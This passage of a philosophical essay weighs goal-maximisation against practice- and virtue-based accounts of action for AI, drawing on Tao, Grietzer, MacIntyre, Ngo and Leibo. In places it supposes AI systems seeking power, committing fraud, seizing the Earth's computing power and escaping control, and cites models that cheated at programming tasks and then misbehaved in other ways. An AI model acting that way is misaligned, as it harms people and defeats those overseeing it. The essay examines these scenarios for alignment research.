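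Tao warns against pursuing one or two of these qualities at the expense of the rest. A field could fill up with astounding conjectures that nobody has any hope of proving, or its mathematicians could keep polishing proofs of classical theorems and discover nothing new. Which quality matters most depends on the state of the field, so mathematicians have to keep revising their judgement. But Tao notices that work that is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in many other ways. He tentatively conjectures that a single notion of quality may underlie all these qualities.

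Tao's example is a theorem that Endre Szemerédi proved in the 1970s about arithmetic progressions, which are lists of numbers with equal gaps, such as 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. The theorem states that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers, however small, contains progressions of every length. Szemerédi's proof was hard to follow, but one step in it, a way of approximating very large networks by simple ones, proved useful for many other problems. Hillel Furstenberg then looked for a radically different proof and found one using the theory of systems that change over time. Other mathematicians found two more. None of the four methods could handle the prime numbers, which are too sparse, but Ben Green and Tao combined ideas from several of them to prove that the primes also contain progressions of every length. One of the ideas they used came from a retracted paper, whose error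 did not affect the part they needed.

It is hard to say which parts of this history were only means. Szemerédi needed his method for networks to prove the theorem, but mathematicians now value the method in its own right. The commuter, by contrast, would have given up the train for a lift, because the train was only a means. A mathematician who learned from a reliable oracle that the theorem was true and stopped there would have missed most of what others gained from the proof.

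### Sorting the merits from what they lead to

In *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer builds a theory of rational action on Tao's account. The title refers to Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Grietzer argues that rational people do not have goals, and that rational machines shouldn't either. Instead, he argues, people take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or athletics. He uses "practice" to mean a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, in which actions that meet the standards well tend to lead to more such actions.

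Grietzer thinks it would be artificial to split Tao's account into a utility function that scores each piece of mathematics and a set of beliefs about which work leads to other work. On his reading, a piece of mathematics is good partly because it builds on earlier good work and tends to lead to more of it, so nobody can separate its value into instrumental and terminal parts.

We could reply that a paper's goodness, like the value of a cell in the corridor, is its own merits plus the discounted goodness of the work it leads to. Suppose a paper has merits of 3 and leads to work with a goodness of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, its goodness would be 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, of which 3 would be terminal and 9 instrumental. Something has to count as merits, because if every paper had merits of 0, a chain of papers leading to more papers would have a total goodness of 0.

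Grietzer accepts that a tendency to produce more good mathematics does not fully define good mathematics. In his comparison with health, a healthy tiger tends to still be a healthy tiger five minutes later, and the same is true of a healthy human, but we can still tell the two apart.

Grietzer disagrees with the reply about what such links are evidence for. If freedom reliably makes people richer, healthier and longer-lived, someone looking for a short list of terminal goals will suspect that it is only a means to wealth, health and long life. Grietzer takes the same fact as evidence that freedom is worth valuing for itself, because it belongs to a group of good things that support one another. He points out that people often defend quantum physics by mentioning the technology it made possible, without meaning that the technology is all it is worth. This is a fair description of how people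 argue, but it doesn't show that they are right, since usefulness can also explain why someone mistakes a means for an end, as Alice's assistant did with vegetables.

A better reason to doubt that goals can be separated from means is that what counts as good mathematics changes as the work goes on. Tao describes how mathematicians gradually realised that a contrast between structure and randomness lies behind all the proofs of Szemerédi's theorem. Nobody could have scored a paper for clarifying this contrast before knowing it existed. A designer who fixed a reward function for mathematics in 1930 would have left it out, and predicting which papers lead to which, however accurately, would not have added it.

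### Dewey's pigs, MacIntyre's chess player and Nguyen's climber

The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people revise their ends in light of their means. He retold Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside it, and the owners find that they like the taste of the roasted meat. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, shut some pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if the value of an end were independent of the means.

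Decision theory has a simpler explanation of why burning down a house to roast a pig is absurd. The owners also want their houses, so a sensible utility function would count the loss. Decision theory has more difficulty accommodating Dewey's view that a goal is a provisional plan, which people change as they learn what they must give up for it and what it leads to. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent has all its preferences before it chooses anything, whereas the owners could hardly have wanted roast pork before they tasted it.

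Grietzer takes the idea of a practice from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who explained it in *After Virtue* (1981) with the example of a child learning chess. The child has no interest in the game but agrees to play for sweets, with extra sweets for winning. He could get sweets in many other ways, so MacIntyre calls them external to chess. As long as he wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat. Suppose he comes to enjoy the kind of analysis and imagination that chess demands. Cheating would no longer get him what he wants, because these goods are internal to the practice. He can get them only by playing chess or something like it, and he needs some experience of the game to recognise them.

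MacIntyre added that practices depend on institutions such as chess clubs and universities, which have to pursue money and status to survive. He thought this pursuit always threatens to corrupt the practices it supports. The same difficulty arises for Grietzer's theory when a machine doing mathematics needs more computers.

Some activities reverse the usual order of ends and means. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes players who adopt a goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it. A climber who would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit does the same. She aims for the summit because she wants a hard climb, which the helicopter would take away. She has to care about the summit while she is on the mountain, or the climb will not absorb her, but she can drop the goal when she gets home.

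One question about Nguyen's players is where their reasons come from. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), the philosopher Joseph Raz denies that adopting a goal gives anyone a reason to take the means to it. Deciding to kill someone, for example, doesn't give a person a reason to poison him. For Raz, the reason to take the means comes from the value of what they make possible, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a goal. A mother who cares only about her career therefore still has a reason to buy food for her child.

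A ball in a basket has no value in itself, so if Raz is right, a basketball player's reason to shoot must come from the value of playing. We could then say that the struggle is her real goal and that trying to score is her means to it. This separates goal from means again, but swaps them. It works less well for the mathematician, who may also enjoy the struggle but still values the theorem when the struggle is over.

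### "Promote x x-ingly"

Grietzer's formula for acting within a practice is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician who follows it tries to influence the future of mathematics by doing good mathematics, not by bribing journal editors. Grietzer extends the formula to moral qualities. Someone who cares about kindness tries to make herself and others kinder, but only by kind means.

The formula works only for certain qualities. Grietzer's "material efficacy condition" requires that, among the actions that belong to the practice, those with the most of the quality are also roughly the best at producing more of it later. A gambler who tried to promote extravagance extravagantly would fail this condition because he would soon run out of money. Acting can meet it. Someone who wants to give great performances could first become President of the United States, since famous directors would then be eager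 to work with her. But she could also start in a small regional theatre, where good performances would bring her better directors, who would help her give better performances.

The condition is limited to "the actions that belong to the practice" because other actions can also advance mathematics. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who promises $100 billion for mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would do more for the future of mathematics than any theorem, but it would not be excellent mathematics. Grietzer therefore claims only a rough match in ordinary circumstances.

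A blood feud also seems to meet the condition, since each cruel act provokes another, but a quality isn't good just because it reproduces itself well. Grietzer partly guards against this problem by requiring that the quality also go along with many simpler things that people already have some reason to value, such as clear explanations and strong theorems in mathematics. This requirement excludes the feud, but it depends on a list of goods that nobody derived from the formula.

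### Refusing to be cruel for the sake of kindness

Mathematics keeps its practitioners on course because most ways of promoting it are themselves mathematics. Kindness has no territory of its own, and there are many unkind ways to bring it about. Grietzer therefore gives a rule with two parts for deciding how to act. Every act gets a rating for kindness, and the agent picks the act with the highest

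f(kindness of the act) + g(expected total kindness of the agent's later acts).

Both f and g are bounded, and the bounds on g are tighter. A small loss of kindness now can therefore be worth a large gain later, but no later gain can make up for a large loss now.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that acts have ratings from −10 to 10 and that f leaves the rating as it is. If K is the expected total for later acts, let g be 4K/(K + 100), which approaches 4 as K grows but never reaches it. An agent at work has three options:

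| Act today | Rating | K | g | Score under the rule | Rating plus K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help a colleague | 8 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 108 |
| Help her a little less and learn to do it better | 7 | 400 | 3.2 | 10.2 | 407 |
| Ruin her career to take over a large charity | −9 | 10,000 | 3.96 | −5.04 | 9,991 |

An agent that maximised total kindness would ruin the colleague, as the last column shows. Under Grietzer's rule, the agent gives up one point of kindness today to learn, but refuses to ruin anyone. It would still refuse if the charity offered a million points instead of 10,000, because g stays below 4 and so no act rated 6 or less can beat the 10 points for helping.

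The rule can give up large future gains when only an unkind act would secure them. If a mildly unkind act, rated −1, were the only way to raise K from 0 to 10,000, the agent would score it at 2.96 and prefer an act rated 8 that achieved nothing afterwards. Grietzer answers that such losses are small in ordinary circumstances, because the condition guarantees that kind acts usually lead to more kindness. He welcomes the losses in extraordinary circumstances, because people know fairly well what it means to act kindly here and now, but a machine that maximised kindness in the distant future would probably be maximising something other than kindness.

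*Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, which had appeared by 2023, states the same rule in almost the same words. A commenter there called the idea tautological and predicted that it would prove circular. The rule is not circular, since anyone who has the ratings can apply it, as the table shows. But all the moral content is in the ratings, and the rule doesn't say how to produce them. *After Orthogonality* suggests that a language model could supply the first ratings and that trained systems could help improve them, with human experts checking the result. This approach would have the same difficulties as learning what Alice wants.

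### Whether this is a utility function after all

The rule tells the agent to maximise a number, so it looks like the consequentialism it is meant to replace. Grietzer concedes in his footnotes that anyone can rewrite a policy as a utility function, as Shah did for the twitching robot and as philosophers do when they turn duties into rankings of outcomes. He uses "consequentialist" more narrowly, to mean someone whose utility for a complete history hardly depends on whether she performs the act in question, if the rest of the history stays the same.

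By this definition, an agent that maximises paperclips is a consequentialist and an agent that follows the kindness rule isn't. The definition is useful because the two agents would behave differently, so we could check which one we had. But it supports a weaker claim than that rational people have no goals, because the kind agent does have a goal, although nobody can describe that goal without describing how the agent acts.

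The rule also shares a problem with the woman who refused to kill, because it gives special weight to whatever the agent is doing now, and that changes over time. Suppose that on Monday the agent can sign an agreement that will force it to ruin its colleague on Tuesday and then put the agent in charge of the charity. On Monday, Tuesday's cruelty counts only as one of the agent's later acts, and K is 9,991. If signing has a rating of 8, it scores 11.96, which beats the other options. On Tuesday the agent would refuse to ruin its colleague, if it still could refuse.

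Grietzer could reply that signing such an agreement is itself cruel and deserves a low rating. That seems right, but the rating would then have to take account of the act's consequences, which moves the agent back toward judging acts by their results. The rule works only if the person or program that rates the acts can tell which consequences are part of an act and which come after it.

### A maximiser that adopts the practice as a policy

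Someone who wants as much good mathematics as possible might accept everything Grietzer says about how mathematics grows and therefore decide to behave like an ordinary good mathematician. It isn't obvious what Grietzer's theory adds to this plan.

Grietzer has two answers. He first compares scientists who promote what they believe by submitting research with scientists who promote it by propaganda, bribery and threats. Citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud*, he says that a community of scientists who each tried to maximise truth would predictably end up doing the latter, because each would trust their own view of where science should go. When scientists limit themselves to research, others can test their contributions and keep the good ones, so the direction of science does not depend on any one person's plan.

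Grietzer also argues that a clever maximiser that accepted this too, and resolved never to cheat, would still not know what it was maximising. Suppose it values philosophy and considers Aristotle's work the finest ever written. It would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece so that philosophers like him keep appearing, and whether the second copy is worth as much as the first. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher trying to write a good book never has to face them, because she only compares the ways her book might influence existing philosophy.

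This is a good argument against assuming that every value comes with a total to maximise. It has less force against a maximiser with modest powers, which could never copy ancient Greece and so could leave the question open. The maximiser follows the practice only as long as it works best, like the commuter with the train. If fraud became a better way of getting good mathematics, the maximiser would abandon honest research, while the other agent would carry on with it. Grietzer allows that his argument might not deter a god-like machine able to simulate whole civilisations. This is a serious concession, because such a machine would also be the hardest for people to stop.

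He also argues that a commitment to practices is more stable. His example is a democratic government that sets up a secret police to find enemies of democracy and gives it more money whenever it reports one. The police then have a reason to find more enemies, and may grow until they distort the government they were meant to protect. If every part of the government acted democratically, success would strengthen democratic habits instead. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat at programming also began to misbehave in other ways. This is consistent with his argument, because it suggests that training a model to act in one way can strengthen other behaviour too. But Grietzer offers no experiment showing that a system trained to promote something by its own methods is more stable than one trained to maximise it.

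### Whether taking over the Earth's computers is mathematics

A machine that follows the formula for mathematics will not bribe editors, but it may still seek more computing power, and Tarsney's results give a reason to expect this of agents with many different goals. Grietzer asks which actions are part of doing mathematics. A human mathematician working on a proof picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. A machine opens a programming tool, searches the web for new papers and perhaps harvests the Earth for computing power. Grietzer admits that it is hard to say where to draw the line, though he thinks the question has an answer.

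Grietzer proposes pairing each practice with a support practice that looks after its needs. A good couples' therapist, for example, helps a relationship without being part of it, and has professional standards for how to do so. Grietzer recognizes that this is not enough, because a machine working as a therapist for a couple on Mars could treat them impeccably and still dismantle the Earth to become a better therapist.

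He therefore turns to qualities that apply to every activity, such as care, honesty, respect and kindness. A machine that did mathematics kindly would leave the Earth alone. This is a sensible answer, but it means that all of the safety comes from kindness. He had argued that the structure of mathematics keeps people within the subject, whereas his case for kindness is that an agent can almost always find an act that is both very kind and effective at making people kinder. That may be true of a teacher or a nurse, but nobody has tested it for a machine that competes with less scrupulous machines for electricity.

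### Aligning machines to virtues

Richard Ngo makes a similar recommendation with less theory in *Aligning to Virtues* (2026). He compares training a machine to have virtues with three alternatives. A machine with goals for the world has a reason to seek power, and it will come into conflict with people who have other goals or don't trust it. Fixed rules will be too strict in some situations and too lax in others. If the machine is obedient, its user can order it to do terrible things, and people will fight over who gives the orders.

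In his view, virtues are more flexible than rules. A machine with a rule against lying might still mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, whereas an honest machine would try to make sure that they understood it correctly. A virtuous machine could also take its circumstances into account, and might treat an instruction differently if it knew that a million copies of itself had received the same one. Honest machines could trust one another, which would give each more reason to stay honest.

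Ngo admits that when a machine has this flexibility to decide for itself, its developers will find it harder to check whether their training has worked. He replies that advanced machines will become harder to check in any case. But developers can still choose how much of the problem to take on, which weakens his reply. For example, an inspector can compare a machine's behaviour with a written rule, but to judge whether the machine was honest, she has to know what it believed and what it was trying to do.

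Several readers objected that virtues are vaguer than goals. People agree in praising duty and honour, but they disagree about what duty requires, and some have killed for honour. One reader asked whether anyone would want a machine to run the American aviation regulator if it was committed to honesty and fairness but did not think hard about whether planes crashed. Another answered that a machine whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. Both examples are caricatures, but they show why neither proposal is enough alone. A kind regulator has to care about what happens to passengers, and Grietzer's rule provides for this only through the ratings, because its other part counts the agent's own later kindness. He mentions a fuller version that also counts the kindness of other agents, but passengers can die in a crash without anyone having been unkind to them.

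The same readers also asked where a machine's virtues would come from. Human virtues developed over centuries, partly through war and conquest. One suggestion in the discussion was to combine several methods, including letting people grow different virtues in different machines and working out what each virtue would lead to. Using that last method to choose virtues means judging them by their consequences, which separates means from ends again.

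### What someone like me does here

The language models in the previous section could perhaps rank outcomes without wanting any of them, by predicting what a helpful assistant would say. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose that people decide in much the same way. Following the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, they model a person as someone who answers three questions:

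1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. What would someone like me do here?

They do not claim that people ask themselves these questions in words. In the model, a network like a language model receives a person's memories and what she now sees, and predicts her next action, which she then takes. If a hungry woman who likes apples sees an apple and a banana on a table, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, or that her community forbids apples, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The community's rule will also lead her to avoid apples elsewhere.

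The theory has no reward or utility function. Goals enter as descriptions, such as "make money", which a role and a situation bring to mind and which then influence the predictions. Many customs are easy to describe this way. Leibo and colleagues mention religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross, although the choice between two and three made no material difference.

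Leibo and colleagues think that theories of reward and theories of prediction can both account for all the facts. A powerful enough predictive network given the text "the goal of this game is to maximise r" will continue with a move that maximises r, so prediction can imitate maximisation. Leibo and colleagues prefer prediction because it is simpler. Researchers who use it do not have to invent a reward function for each study, and it explains where tastes come from, which theories of reward usually leave unexplained. For example, a person who remembers many happy hours listening to Mongolian folk music concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it, so she chooses it again.

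The account of taste is attractive, and it resembles Dewey's view that people find out what they want by acting. The claim of simplicity is less convincing, because Leibo and colleagues assume that the network's choices already reflect fairly sensible and stable preferences. These preferences serve the same purpose as a reward function, but the theory doesn't list them because they are inside the network. Leibo and colleagues also contrast language models, which learn by imitating people, with earlier plans to build powerful systems by reinforcement learning. That contrast was clearer in 2024 than it is now, since developers have since trained the same models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming.

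For Leibo and colleagues, behaviour is appropriate if a community approves of it, whereas excellence in Grietzer's sense requires a practice to produce more good work. The community could have approved of something else, and Leibo and colleagues accept that such standards can keep harmful customs going. Under Grietzer's standard, mathematicians can all approve of a style of research and still find that their field has stagnated, as in Tao's examples.

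Furstenberg is a hard case for the theory of appropriateness. Szemerédi's theorem already had a proof, which a mathematician would usually have tried to simplify or extend, but Furstenberg looked for a completely different kind of proof. Leibo and colleagues could explain this by saying that he was the kind of person who looks for new methods. But if he had simplified the old proof, they could have called him the kind of person who simplifies old proofs. Unless someone can say in advance what kind of person he is, the answer to the third question can be made to fit whatever he does, just as a utility function over whole histories can.
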